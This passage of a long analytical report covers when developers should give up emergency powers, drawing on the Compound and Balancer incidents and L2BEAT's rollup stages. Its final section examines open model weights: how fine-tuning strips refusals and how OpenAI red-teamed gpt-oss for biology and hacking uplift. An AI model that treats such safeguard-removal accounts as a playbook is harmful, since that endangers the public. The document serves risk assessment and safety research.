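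| Bug bounty | The reward, the money at stake and the number of unread reports | When deposits outgrow the reward |
| Second implementation | What the two teams shared, and every disagreement between the versions | After a change to either version |
| Time in use | The number of years at each level of deposits | No fixed date, but it counts for less when attackers get better tools |
| AI search | The models, the cost, the share of planted flaws found and all serious findings | After three months, or when a stronger model comes out |

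The developer should repeat the AI search for flaws in the last days before it gives up control, using the strongest model it can get and at least one from another company. If the search finds a serious flaw, repairing it changes the code, so most of the evidence on file no longer applies and the audits and proofs have to cover the new version.

It also helps to count how many successive models have found nothing serious. Five clean results in a row would be encouraging but, by the same reasoning as the rule of three, they can't rule out a 45% chance that the next model will find a flaw. A developer who has no proof of a contract's main properties should keep at least the power to make emergency repairs if the contract holds a lot of money.

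## Using delays and expiry dates

A developer that isn't ready to give up a power can limit when it can be used. A delay makes the developer wait before using the power, and an expiry date ends the power on a set date. Both protect users from the developer and from anyone who steals its keys, but either can leave the developer unable to act in an emergency.

### From proposal to execution

A timelock is usually a smart contract that owns another contract, so people can use the owner's powers only through the timelock. Where token holders vote on changes, a change typically goes through five steps.

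1. Someone with enough votes submits a proposal. It contains the exact function calls to run, including the address of any new code.
2. After a short review period, token holders vote.
3. If the proposal passes, anyone can send it to the timelock, which stores a fingerprint of the calls and the earliest time they may run.
4. During the delay, users who dislike the change can withdraw. An account with the right to cancel can remove the change from the queue.
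5. After the delay, someone triggers the change. The timelock checks the time and the fingerprint, then runs the calls.

The fingerprint prevents anyone from substituting different code after the vote. But the approved code may still be harmful, so the delay protects users only if somebody reads the code in time.

The timelock delays repairs as well as other changes. Users may need days or weeks to leave, while a thief may need only minutes, so no single delay is both long enough for users and short enough for an emergency repair.

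### Two mistakes at Compound

Compound is a lending service on Ethereum that rewards its users with a token called COMP, whose holders vote on changes to the service. In 2021 each change took about a week, with two days of review, three of voting and two in a timelock. Proposal 62, which altered how Compound distributed COMP, went through the whole process and took effect on September 29. It contained a coding mistake that let some users claim far more COMP than they had earned.

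Compound's founder, Robert Leshner, said at most 280,000 COMP were exposed, because the contract held no more than that. Those tokens were worth roughly $90 million. He also said nobody could switch off the distribution without the seven-day process. Compound had a guardian who could pause some functions, such as new borrowing, but not claims for COMP.

A separate contract stored COMP for future rewards and released it whenever anyone called a public function, which nobody had done for about two months. On October 3, before the repair could take effect, somebody called the function and sent about 202,000 more COMP to the faulty contract. The repair took effect around October 9. Users' deposits were not at risk and some recipients returned their tokens, but people could exploit a publicly known mistake for ten days. Nobody had stopped Proposal 62 in the week before it took effect, when the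 mistake could have been caught.

On August 30, 2022, Compound switched to a new price feed that failed to return a price for ether. The code needs that price to check whether loans are covered, so transactions in the ether market failed. Going back to the old feed required another vote and delay, and the market stayed frozen for about a week, though nobody stole anything. An emergency power limited to restoring the previous feed could have ended the freeze much sooner, if the old feed was still safe.

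### The rounding flaw in Balancer

Balancer is an exchange where users deposit tokens in shared pools and earn fees when other people trade with those pools. Depositors receive pool tokens, which represent shares of the pool. The flaw that an attacker exploited in November 2025 affected Composable Stable Pools, which hold tokens that trade at nearly equal prices or at a known exchange rate.

Before a trade, the code multiplied token amounts by an exchange rate and always rounded the result down. Brener, Lo Buglio and colleagues (2025), writing for OpenZeppelin, give an example in which the rate is about 1.058, so 17 of a token's smallest units should become 17.99. The code rounds this down to 17, a loss of about 5.5%. The loss is negligible for ordinary trades, which involve trillions of these units or more. In a code comment, the developers described the effect as "expected to be minimal".

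The attacker made the effect large in three steps.

1. They traded until the pool held only tiny amounts of its tokens.
2. They made dozens of small trades, choosing amounts that lost the most to rounding. Each round of trades lowered the code's estimate of the pool's total value, and therefore the price of pool tokens.
3. They bought pool tokens at the reduced price and kept the difference.

Balancer let users combine many trades in a batch and settle only at the end. The attacker could therefore complete all three steps in one transaction, using pool tokens they didn't yet own.

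In Balancer's original stable pools, the same rounding was harmless because the code adjusted only for the number of decimal places. Brener and colleagues trace the flaw to July 16, 2021, when the developers added exchange rates to the calculation for one type of pool. In September, the developers made the same change to the type that became the Composable Stable Pool. According to an earlier version of the code comment, there was no rounding error unless someone changed this part of the calculation.

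Four firms audited Balancer's second version, but their assignments left a gap. The table combines the accounts of Brener and colleagues, Trail of Bits' *Balancer hack analysis and guidance for the DeFi ecosystem* (2025) and Rekt's *Balancer*.

| Reviewer and date | Subject | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| OpenZeppelin, February to March 2021 | The original pools and the vault that holds the tokens | The flaw didn't exist yet |
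| Trail of Bits, April 2021 | Balancer's second version | The flaw didn't exist yet, but the team found similar rounding problems |
| OpenZeppelin, August to September 2021 | Changes to the original stable pools | The affected types of pool were outside the scope |
| Trail of Bits, October 2021 | Linear pools, a related type | The team reported the rounding problem with "undetermined severity" |
| Certora, 2022 | Proofs that pools could cover what they owed | The proofs left out the detailed arithmetic |
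| Trail of Bits, September 2022 | Composable Stable Pools | The mathematics library was outside the scope |

In its October 2021 review, Trail of Bits couldn't tell whether anyone could exploit the rounding in linear pools as Balancer had configured them, so it recommended more testing. The firm now says the attacker used the vulnerability it had reported. A developer planning to give up its emergency powers should therefore first resolve any finding of unknown severity, even if nobody has found a way to exploit it.

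### How the pause windows ran out

Balancer's *Emergency Pause* describes the original arrangement, in which a few authorised people could halt trading and new deposits in an emergency during the first three months after launch. Users could still withdraw during a pause, and pausing gave nobody access to their money. The power then expired, and the system became, in Balancer's word, "unstoppable".

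Later pools had a pause window of six months, which began when the developers deployed the factory, the contract that creates pools of a given type. A pool created from the same factory in the seventh month therefore had no pause window.

Balancer reconsidered after another flaw came to light in August 2023. It warned depositors to leave and said that more than 99.7% of the money originally at risk was safe. The warning gave most depositors time to leave, but an attacker then took about $900,000 from the deposits still exposed, according to an early estimate in Blockworks' *Balancer pools exploited after last week’s vulnerability reveal*.

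In April 2024 *Payload PR*, a proposal on Balancer's forum, argued that the power to pause every affected pool would have prevented all the losses. It introduced version 6 of the Composable Stable Pool, with a four-year pause window ending in February 2028, and called this a shift away from "truly unstoppable pools". A pool still paused when the window ended could stay paused for another 180 days. Trading would then resume, and nobody could pause the pool again.

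Version 5 pools had already passed their six-month limit, and nobody could extend it. Under the proposal, people would no longer be able to create version 5 pools about two months later, but existing depositors could stay. In January 2025 Hypernative (2025), a company that monitors blockchains for attacks, asked for authority to pause version 6 pools automatically. Balancer later granted it.

### The attack of November 3, 2025

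Hypernative detected unusual trades at 07:46 UTC. Its emergency controls triggered within 20 minutes, according to Rekt, and version 6 was frozen about a minute later, but nobody could freeze version 5.

The attacker had also published a helper contract containing the calculations needed for the theft, and other people copied the attack. The first copy came at 08:39, 53 minutes after the original, and copycats were still active a week later. They could also attack other exchanges that had reused Balancer's code. The operators of one affected blockchain, Berachain, halted the whole network.

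Users of version 5 could protect themselves by withdrawing, but they first had to learn of the danger. Rekt reports that a security firm posted a public warning within about half an hour, while Balancer's official account took more than eight hours to confirm the attack. A right to withdraw gives users little protection against an attack this fast.

Balancer's final report put the theft at $121.1 million and the amount protected or recovered at $45.7 million, according to AMBCrypto's *Balancer recovers $45.7M after $121M hack*. Some other estimates are higher, partly because they include losses at exchanges that copied Balancer's code. The largest rescues used quite different methods. The figures for the last three come from Xeonus and 0xDanko, in *[BIP-892] Distribution of Rescued Funds from Balancer v2 November 3rd 2025 Attacks*.

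| Response | Approximate amount | Where the money was |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing version 6 pools | $19.3 million | Still in the pools |
| StakeWise recovering tokens it had issued | $19.7 million | In the attacker's hands |
| Balancer and Certora emptying older pools | $4.1 million | Still in the pools |
| Outside rescuers acting before the thieves | $3.9 million | Under attack |

At least $19.3 million of the $45.7 million in protected money had never been stolen. Subtracting only the rest from the theft leaves a loss of about $95 million. AMBCrypto instead subtracts the full $45.7 million and concludes that attackers still controlled $75.4 million.

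StakeWise recovered about as much as the pause protected. It had kept control over the tokens it issued, and CertiK's *Balancer Incident Analysis* says StakeWise destroyed about $19 million worth in the attacker's wallets. This power works even after a theft, but it is much more dangerous than a pause because whoever holds it could destroy an innocent user's tokens.

### How much the pause saved

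Versions 5 and 6 had the same flaw, and an attacker exploited it when Balancer could pause only version 6. Balancer had set the expiry dates for both pause powers without knowing about the flaw, so the case resembles a natural experiment, in which circumstances give similar groups different treatment. A simple reading is that the pause saved version 6 and would have saved version 5 too.

The timing makes this reading too strong. Barda, Zaikin and Vanunu (2025), in *How an Attacker Drained $128M from Balancer Through Rounding Error Exploitation*, found that the first transaction alone took about $63 million from two pools. A pause can't interrupt a transaction that is already running, so one that began right after the first transaction could have saved at most about $58 million of the $121.1 million total, or about half. If Balancer itself lost $113 million, as CertiK estimates, the maximum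 is about $50 million.

A pause after 20 minutes would have saved less. Barda and colleagues say the attacker drained $128 million from Balancer and its copies in under 30 minutes, while Rekt describes thefts lasting just over an hour. If the shorter estimate is right, much of the money was probably gone before version 6 was frozen.

The pools also differed in ways unrelated to the pause. The attacker chose which to rob first and had a reason to start with those that offered the most money. Some version 6 pools may have survived the first 20 minutes because they were smaller or harder to exploit. It is also unclear whether they escaped unharmed, because ForkLog, summarising Balancer's preliminary report, says only that they "avoided extensive depletion".

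The pause could therefore have saved at most $19.3 million in version 6. Without the pause, some depositors would have withdrawn in time, and rescuers might have reached some of the pools first. But with copycats active for a week, much of the money would probably have been stolen. BlockSec's *In-Depth Analysis* (2025) also concludes that Balancer's inability to pause increased the losses and allowed more copycat attacks. The evidence supports a longer pause window, but not the claim that one would have prevented most of the theft.

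Faster monitoring might not have helped with the first transaction either. Hypernative's system watches for malicious contracts from the moment someone deploys them, but this attacker's contract carried out the theft while it was being deployed. A limit in the pool's own code, such as letting trades remove no more than a tenth of its tokens per hour, could have stopped a single transaction from emptying it. Trail of Bits recommends such limits as a second line of defence. They need no key holder, so a developer can keep them after giving up every other control, but they restrict large legitimate trades.

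### Stopping quickly and changing slowly

A pause and an upgrade need different rules because they can do different amounts of harm. A mistaken pause delays users but can be lifted, whereas a malicious upgrade can take all their money. A small group should therefore be able to stop the system immediately, while any change to its code should require approval from more people and a long delay.

The number of signatures affects both speed and safety. Suppose each council member has a 50% chance of answering an emergency call within ten minutes and, as in Buterin's model of security councils, a 10% chance of being "broken", meaning dishonest or under someone else's control. If the members are independent, the chances are as follows.

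| Signatures required | Enough members answer in time | Enough members are broken to act |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 8 | 99.6% | 57% |
| 3 of 7 | 77% | 2.6% |
| 4 of 7 | 50% | 0.27% |
| 6 of 8 | 14% | 0.002% |

Requiring six of eight members to agree is sensible for changing the code but not for an emergency stop. Buterin proposes letting any single member delay a rollup's withdrawals, while requiring six to overrule the code. This is acceptable only if the delay ends automatically and a lone member can't keep renewing it.

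Which transactions a system should delay or block depends on how a thief would get the money out. A rollup has to delay withdrawals, because a false withdrawal is the main danger. Balancer's pause blocks trades but leaves withdrawals open so that users can take their funds out. Open withdrawals may also help a thief who has already tricked the system into crediting them with tokens. Balancer's attacker got the tokens credited in one transaction and withdrew them in a second.

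A pause also has to last until the repair is ready, or attackers can wait for it to end. Lido's GateSeal is an emergency switch that lets a committee pause a fixed list of contracts for a fixed period. Lido warns that voters may need longer than that to decide on a response. For a newer circuit breaker, it set the initial pause at 21 days, which allows about ten days for two votes, four for the timelock and seven for analysis and coordination.

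An emergency pause must not block the functions needed for a repair. Maple's *Emergency Pause* describes how administrators of a lending service can pause everything except a named function, which lets them leave open the one they need for the repair.

Some systems, including Balancer's pools, have code that nobody can repair. Pausing such a system is still useful, because users can withdraw before the thieves return. A developer can therefore give up the power to upgrade a system years before giving up the power to pause it.

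### Abuse and theft of the pause power

A pause power can do serious harm even if its holder can't take any money. *Payload PR* warns that someone could coerce Balancer into pausing its pools and revoking everyone else's right to restart them. Depositors could still leave, but the exchange would stop working. A thief with the key could demand a ransom by threatening to do the same. On a lending service, a pause could also prevent borrowers from repaying their loans while their collateral lost value.

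Automation adds another party to trust. When Hypernative asked for the power to pause Balancer pools, forum members asked who controlled the address that would use it, and whether the power extended to contracts that were not Balancer pools. Hypernative said it had found no way to exploit this, but it changed the code to accept only addresses from Balancer's own register of pools, and it commissioned an audit. These questions were worth asking before the vote because a mistake in an emergency control can itself create a vulnerability.

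In late 2025, *[BIP-883] Emergency Safe Governance Improvements Q4 2025* made it easier to stop Balancer by reducing the signatures required for emergency actions from four of seven to three. The proposal wrongly describes this as a majority, but it also requires the three signers to come from at least two organisations. Under the table's assumptions, the change raises the chance of a timely response from 50% to 77% and makes it about nine times as likely that broken members can act.

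The proposal also removed the emergency group's power to disable one function permanently. No emergency required that power, and a thief with the keys could have used it to do lasting damage. Emergency powers should generally be limited to reversible actions, because the people using them have little time to check their decisions.

### Choosing an expiry date

An expiry date limits how long users have to trust the holder of a power, but it also commits the developer to a decision before the evidence is available. Balancer's first pause windows lasted three or six months, but the flaw in its code went unexploited for more than four years. Even a four-year window starting when the flaw first appeared in July 2021 would have ended about four months before the attack. Balancer could pause version 6 only because a new window had started with its new factory in 2024, although the flawed calculation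 was much older.

A developer could start the window for intervening at the last change to the code and give each new pool a full window. This would have prevented people from creating pools that nobody could ever pause. But old code can be as dangerous as new code, so the developer also needs to repeat its search for flaws before the window closes. If the search finds serious flaws and the developer can't extend the window, it should urge users to leave while it can still protect those who are slow to act.

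Developers can also let users vote on whether to renew the power. ENS, a service that gives Ethereum accounts readable names, created a security council in 2024 that can cancel a proposal waiting in the timelock but can't start or alter one. According to ENS DAO, the organisation of token holders that runs the service, anyone could revoke this power after two years. The two years were meant to give the organisation time to fix weaknesses in its voting system.

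As the July 24, 2026 deadline approached, token holders approved a two-year extension in principle (ENS DAO's *[EP 6.45] [Social] Renewal of the Security Council*) but then rejected the proposal to carry it out (avsa.eth's *[EP 6.49] [Executable] Renewal of the Security Council (Term 2)*). A further proposal was to elect a new council with a tighter mandate (katherine.eth's *[EP 6.50] [Social] Election of the New ENS DAO Security Council*). Five of its eight members, instead of four, would have to agree before it acted, and members who exceeded their mandate could be removed.

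Renewal lets people respond to new evidence, but it weakens the promise that the power will end. Users who want a system that nobody can stop can't rely on an expiry date that a vote could postpone. A developer could instead set a final date that no vote can extend, and require a yearly vote to keep the power until then. If a vote failed or wasn't held, the power would end early.

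## Handing control from people to code in stages

Rollup developers hand over control in steps instead of setting an expiry date, which could arrive before the system is ready. Each step has published conditions that outsiders can check.

A contract on Ethereum holds the deposits of a rollup's users. An operator called the sequencer collects and orders the rollup's transactions, then posts a state root, a short fingerprint of everyone's resulting balances, to Ethereum. The contract pays withdrawals according to the state roots it has accepted, so it has to reject false ones. *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (Ishmaev, Anceaume and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways of checking them. An optimistic rollup accepts a state root unless somebody proves it wrong during a challenge period, typically about a week. A ZK rollup accepts one only with a zero-knowledge proof that the balances follow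 from the transactions. Neither check protects users from someone who can replace the contract that performs it.

### The three stages

In November 2022, Buterin proposed a set of steps in a forum thread called *Proposed milestones for rollups taking off training wheels*. The training wheels are the powers that people keep until they trust the code. Coinbase, the company behind the rollup Base, replied that a standard risk assessment would help its customers compare rollups. L2BEAT turned the proposal into a precise framework in June 2023 and has revised it several times.

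| | Stage 0 | Stage 1 | Stage 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is in control | A few people or companies | The code, unless a security council overrules it | The code |
| Who can challenge a false result on an optimistic rollup | At least five outsiders | Anyone, or a list that includes the council's members | Anyone |
| Security council | No rules | At least eight members, 75% of whom must agree | May act only on errors detected on the blockchain |
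| Notice of other upgrades | None | 7 days to leave | 30 days to leave |

The single principle behind Stage 1 is that, apart from bugs, compromising at least 75% of the council should be the only way to block a withdrawal forever or push through a false one. L2BEAT counts several addresses that belong to one organisation as one member, and it expects members to come from different companies and countries. The council must publish its members' names or pseudonyms.

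At Stage 2, the council can step in only with proof of an error, such as a disagreement between two independent proof systems. Under Buterin's original text, which OP Labs quotes, a council can also step in if one system accepts two different results for the same transactions, or if nobody has submitted a valid proof for seven days. The contracts of Polygon zkEVM, a rollup, switch the system into an emergency mode if two valid proofs contradict each other.

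Developers don't all take the steps in the same order. According to a reply about StarkNet in the same thread, the rollup had required proofs from the start but would open up its operation last. According to Base's *Security Council*, Base began letting anyone challenge its results in October 2024, gave a council control over upgrades in April 2025, and reached Stage 1 after that.

### Why a high stage can go with dangerous code

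A very unsafe rollup could qualify for Stage 2. A team could write a single experimental proof system, skip the audits, let anyone submit challenges, and deploy the contracts without an upgrade key or a council. Nobody could upgrade the contracts, so users would need no notice of upgrades. The rollup would appear to meet all three Stage 2 requirements, but its users could lose all their funds to the first serious flaw.

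According to L2BEAT, a rollup's stage indicates its security only if the team hands control to the code when the people holding that control have become a greater risk than bugs. L2BEAT is working on a separate measure of code safety, and the main difficulty is reviewing the audits of so many projects.

L2BEAT's *New Stage 1 requirements for L2 proving systems*, published in February 2026, closes part of this gap. A ZK rollup at Stage 1 must publish the source code of its proof system, along with instructions for regenerating the contract that checks the proofs. Outsiders can then confirm that the deployed contract matches the published code, but they must still work out whether that code is correct.

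### How long an exit window lasts

Users have less time to leave than the delay before an upgrade, because withdrawing also takes time. Suppose an upgrade takes effect 30 days after its announcement and a withdrawal takes 7 days. Anyone who starts withdrawing after day 23 will still be waiting when the new code takes effect, and that code could cancel the withdrawal. The exit window is therefore 23 days. If an emergency team can also pause withdrawals for 10 days, the window may shrink to 13. To guarantee users 30 days, the developer would need a delay of 47 days.

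Leaving without the operator's help also takes some skill. Users have to work out their balance from data the rollup has published on Ethereum, then send a transaction there. IPTF, an Ethereum Foundation project on privacy for institutions, notes that Ethereum's cheaper form of storage keeps data for only about 18 days, so somebody has to archive it. Users with money in a lending service or a trading pool need a special contract to turn their position into something they can withdraw, and most services have no such contract. Users who hold no ether on Ethereum itself can't pay the transaction fee. Even with 30 days' notice, an exit window may protect an exchange with its own engineers much better than it protects an ordinary customer.

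Most projects don't offer even this much. Ishmaev and colleagues examined 129 projects listed by L2BEAT and found that in about 86% of them, somebody could upgrade the contracts without giving users an exit window. In about half, the operator that posts results could freeze withdrawals. IPTF concludes that an escape route is no guarantee if the operator can remove it with an upgrade.

The 86% figure measures exposure, not abuse. Ishmaev and colleagues also collected 32 incidents from 2022 to 2025, most of which involved sequencers that stopped working or left out transactions. The figure gives a tiny project the same weight as one that holds billions. Some of these projects may also be at Stage 1, which lets a security council upgrade a rollup without any delay.

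### Where rollups stood in 2026

L2BEAT's *Activity* listed 81 projects on October 29, 2026. It classed 19 as rollups, three as close relatives that store their data outside Ethereum, and 59 as "Other". Bankless' *Keeping L2s Honest* explains that to count as a rollup, a project must use a proof system and check every change of balances on Ethereum. The "Other" group includes Blast and Soneium, whose operators have blocked particular users or tokens.

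That list gives each project's type but not its stage. L2BEAT's *Stage 1 update*, from April 2026, names five optimistic rollups at Stage 1: Arbitrum One, Base, OP Mainnet, Ink and Unichain. Starknet, a ZK rollup, also met the requirements in late 2025, so at least six of the 19 rollups had reached Stage 1. Bankless counted eight Stage 1 projects in August 2025, so there is little sign of growth since then.

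Almost no rollups have reached Stage 2. CoinDesk (2024) reported in September that none of the leading rollups had. Seidl wrote in May 2026, in *Which Ethereum L2s are Stage 1 or Stage 2 rollups?*, that very few networks had. Four years after Buterin published his proposal, the largest rollups still keep a council that can overrule their code.

Caution explains part of the delay. Seidl describes proof systems as among the most complex software anyone has released, and a bug in one can lose all deposits. OP Labs encouraged several teams to build different proof systems in parallel. It admitted that this slowed the rollup Optimism's progress to Stage 1, but expected it to help at Stage 2, where independent systems can check one another.

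Opening a proof system to everyone is also harder for small rollups. An older system from Offchain Labs, the company behind Arbitrum, is vulnerable to attacks that can cause severe delays unless the operator restricts who may submit challenges. The newer version removes the restriction but requires large deposits from the people who use it, and Offchain Labs discourages smaller chains from adopting it.

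Users have put little pressure on developers to move through the stages faster. On October 29, 2026, RISE and Robinhood Chain, both in the "Other" group, each handled more activity than Arbitrum One. Lighter, a ZK rollup, handled about 90% of all rollup activity. In February, L2BEAT had reported that Lighter would fail the new Stage 1 requirements because it had not published the source code for one of its contracts. The activity figures are counts of operations, so they don't show where users keep most of their money.

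### Optimism's way back

On June 10, 2024, Optimism let anyone post and challenge results on its main rollup, OP Mainnet. On August 16, it switched this system off because of bugs. L2BEAT's *Stages update* explains that a multisig run by the Optimism Foundation could replace the open procedure with one in which only the Foundation could post or challenge results. If ten of its 13 members agreed, a security council could still reverse a false result before anyone withdrew money based on it.

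L2BEAT at first accepted this arrangement as Stage 1. In January 2025 it described how a dishonest Foundation could abuse it:

1. Switch to the restricted procedure.
2. Bribe four council members to do nothing, which leaves only nine.
3. Post a false result.
4. Wait seven days for the challenge period to end.
5. Withdraw all the money.

A higher threshold would make the attack easier, because the theft succeeds unless the council acts. If all 13 members had to agree, the Foundation would need to bribe only one. If each member has a 10% chance of being broken, as in Buterin's model, the chance that at least four are broken is about 3.4%, and the chance that at least ten are broken is about two in 100 million.

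Optimism was right to keep a fallback, since the flaws were discovered within ten weeks. The weakness was that the fallback gave one organisation back powers that the previous step had removed, with no time limit. Under the rule L2BEAT announced in January 2025, a small team may still pause a rollup in an emergency, but the pause must expire and the team must wait before using it again. By the end of that year, Optimism and its sister rollups had a pause that expired automatically.

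Stage 2 would have made the August 2024 repair much harder. A council that may act only on errors detected on the blockchain can't respond to a flaw that a researcher reports privately before it has caused such an error. An ordinary upgrade would take at least 30 days, during which the published repair could reveal the flaw to thieves. By comparison, Zcash's developers repaired the Orchard flaw within days of its discovery.

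A friendly researcher could sometimes get around this by triggering the emergency deliberately, for example by submitting two valid proofs of contradictory results. This wouldn't work for a flaw in how the contract pays out withdrawals, because such a flaw may never produce contradictory proofs. Before accepting the limits of Stage 2, a developer should count how many of the flaws it has already repaired would have met the test for emergency action.

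### The walkaway test

Several projects used a gap in the Stage 1 rules that let a rollup qualify while giving its security council a routine job, such as producing proofs when the operator failed. In late 2025 L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update* proposed closing the gap with the walkaway test, which requires a Stage 1 rollup to keep its guarantees even if the council is permanently inactive. The council could still repair bugs and make upgrades, but users could no longer depend on it for anything else.

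L2BEAT gave three examples:

- **Starknet** let any three of its 12 council members step in if the operator stopped or censored users. Producing proofs takes a lot of computing equipment, and it was unclear whether the members could do it in time. Nobody had specified how a blocked user should contact them.
- **Kinto**, a rollup that had since lost its Stage 1 status, relied on its eight council members to challenge false results. A false result would succeed only if all eight refused to act.
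- **Scroll** let a small team pause the rollup indefinitely and gave a minority of the council the power to restart it. A pause that expired automatically would make that power unnecessary.

In theory, each arrangement needs only a few honest members, but those members must also be reachable, equipped and willing to act. L2BEAT said projects were increasingly choosing such arrangements and losing interest in stronger proof systems.

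*Feedback and Counterproposal on L2Beat's Stage 1 Requirements Proposed Update*, a post on Starknet's forum, argued that the test belongs in Stage 2 and that full control by code should move to a new Stage 3, which would protect users from a malicious council as well as an absent one. It also argued that an operator that leaves out transactions is the more pressing danger. A user can force a transaction through Ethereum, but this is slow, and a borrower on a rollup may lose their collateral within seconds.

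The counterproposal would spare Starknet a downgrade, so its source has an interest in the outcome. The counterproposal's point about speed is still sound, because a guarantee that takes days to enforce is of little use to a borrower. But that point doesn't undermine the test itself, which any developer can apply whatever L2BEAT calls the result. The test had not taken effect by February 2026, when L2BEAT's new rules still allowed a minority of the council to produce a rollup's proofs at Stage 1.

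### A shorter challenge period

In April 2026 L2BEAT relaxed another rule, cutting the minimum challenge period from seven days to five at Stage 1 but keeping it at seven for Stage 2. The seven-day minimum allows for an attack by a majority of the computers that run Ethereum. L2BEAT estimated that the community would need about six days to notice such an attack and move to a new version of the network, plus a day to submit the challenge. It decided that Stage 1 rollups don't have to survive this, since a council that can change the code instantly is a more likely threat. The five-day minimum allows one day to outbid an attacker who pays to keep challenges out and four days for network failures.

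Arbitrum One's period had already been below the old limit, at six days and eight hours. Its developers had set the period assuming that Ethereum adds a block every 13 seconds, but Ethereum later changed to 12. L2BEAT let the rollup keep its label while discussing the reduction. The discrepancy did no known harm, but in an immutable contract it would have been permanent. A developer that plans to give up upgrades should look for every setting that depends on how another system behaves.

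### Too much control or too little

Lehman argues that Stage 2 still leaves too much control, because anyone who can upgrade the rollup may halt it or censor its users after 30 days' notice. Removing the upgrade key may not be enough. He describes a design with immutable contracts in which an administrator can still block all forced transactions by setting their size limit to zero. An administrator who can create or withhold the token that users need to pay fees has a similar power. His alternatives include rollups whose rules are defined entirely by software that users choose to run, and rollups that Ethereum would check, so that only a change to Ethereum could alter them. Building the second kind would require major changes to Ethereum.

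Outsiders may also control the assets on a rollup, whatever its stage. L2BEAT rated the exchange dYdX v3 as Stage 1 because its operators couldn't block withdrawals. But the exchange held only USDC, and Circle, which issues USDC, could have frozen any user's money. *Ethereum Settlement Score (ESS)* estimates that only about 28% of the value on Arbitrum One and Base relied on Ethereum's security in the month it examined. The rest came through outside bridges or consisted of tokens created on the rollups, and a higher stage would do less to protect it.

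The opposite worry is that a public ranking rewards developers for giving up control before their code is ready. Labels clearly influence developers. When L2BEAT tightened its rules for councils in December 2023, Arbitrum DAO's *Constitutional AIP* proposed changing Arbitrum's council so that the rollup wouldn't fall back to Stage 0, and token holders approved it. The voting page lists L2BEAT itself as the proposal's author.

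So far, though, the ranking has not led the largest rollups to move to Stage 2. The clearer side effect, which led to the walkaway test, is that projects met the wording of a rule while people kept doing the work. Some reviewers also resist further steps. *Arbitrum Security Council Recommendations*, a review of a council that safeguards over $14 billion, advised letting the council keep its power to take emergency action instead of limiting it to a veto.

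L2BEAT's rules specify which controls a developer must have given up at each stage, but not what evidence it should have first. A developer can add its own conditions. The following sequence is a suggestion that draws on the rollups' experience, and nobody has tested it as a whole.

| Step | Evidence to have first | Way back |
|---|---|---|
| Run the proof system while people can still overrule it | Audits and tests on a private network | Switch it off |
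| Let anyone post and challenge results | A period in use without unexplained errors, and a practised shutdown | A pause that expires, with the council in charge of repairs |
| Give a council sole control of urgent upgrades | A passed walkaway test, and a drill that reaches enough members | The council can overrule the code |
| Limit the council to provable errors | Independent proof systems, and a review of whether past flaws would have qualified | Emergency action on proof, or an upgrade after 30 days |
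| Remove upgrades altogether | Machine-checked proofs of the main properties, and a clean search with the newest AI tools | None |

A developer can stop permanently at any of these steps, and may have no reason to take the last one if its users can realistically leave within 30 days.

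## Judging whether a model's weights can be published

A developer can give up the ability to repair a smart contract if it has good evidence that the code will keep working as intended. An AI model needs a different test because it can do harm even when it works properly. Once its weights are public, other people can alter it, and an altered copy may help its user plan an attack. The developer therefore has to judge both the model it publishes and the most dangerous version that someone could plausibly make from it.

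Safeguards that users can remove, such as filters and refusals, matter little in this judgement. Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Developers have tried to make safeguards that resist removal, but when outsiders tested these, the best lasted only several hundred steps of hostile training, each of which adjusts the weights slightly. Altered image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic images of child sexual abuse.

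Most people who want a model without safeguards don't need the skill to remove them. Tse and colleagues point out that a professional team can remove them once and publish the result for ordinary users to download. A host can admit researchers and turn criminals away, but anyone can download published weights. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers should set a stricter limit on dangerous capabilities for open models than for hosted ones, so a model could be acceptable behind a host's filters but too dangerous to publish.

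### What developers test

Capability tests measure a model's knowledge and skills in fields such as biology and hacking. Outside testers look for dangers that the developer's staff missed or would prefer not to find. A developer can also train a private "helpful-only" version that complies with harmful requests, then repeat the capability tests on it to learn what the model can do without its safeguards. Casper and colleagues call it necessary to test open models after tampering with them, but they knew of only one leading open model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported fine-tuning it for harmful uses before release.

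These tests are better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. If the developer's testers can alter the model to do something dangerous, attackers can too. If the testers fail, the developer has learned only that the methods and money they had were not enough. Attackers can keep trying, with better tools, for as long as copies exist.

### OpenAI's worst-case study of gpt-oss

Before releasing gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, OpenAI asked whether attackers could fine-tune the model to reach "High" capability in biology and chemistry or in hacking, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). In biology, "High" means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance what open models could do in biology.

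*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how OpenAI tested what an attacker could do with the weights of gpt-oss. The company assumed an attacker with technical expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could retrain gpt-oss but not build a similar model from scratch. Acting as that attacker, it made a version that refused almost nothing and was no worse at general tasks. It then trained versions to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking, and kept all these versions private.

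They compared the biology version with o3, a hosted model that OpenAI had rated below High, and with three open models from Chinese developers.

| Biology test | Compared with o3 | Compared with open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical knowledge that experts rarely write down | One point better | About equal to Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory procedures | Worse | Slightly better than DeepSeek R1 |
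| Long answers about creating biological threats | Worse | No clear difference |
| Solving problems with unpublished procedures | Worse | Clearly better |

SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, helped run four more tests. On average, the altered gpt-oss scored about the same as o3 and 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1 with a web browser.

Extra training made little difference to the model's hacking ability. The altered model still scored below o3 on competition problems, and neither model could complete any of the simulated network attacks without hints. Most of its failures came from managing its time badly, misusing its tools and giving up on promising approaches, which had little to do with security.

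OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that the altered model didn't reach High in either field. On most of the biology tests, an existing open model scored at or near the level of the gpt-oss version that OpenAI planned to publish. Wallace and colleagues accept that the release may have slightly increased what open models could do in biology.

Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned gpt-oss but not its rivals, so they probably overstated its lead over other open models. This makes the answer to the second question more reassuring. The answer to the first question is weaker, because they trained gpt-oss on fairly small datasets and gave it simple tools, and a determined attacker might get more out of it. Most of the biology tests also used harmless tasks in place of dangerous ones.

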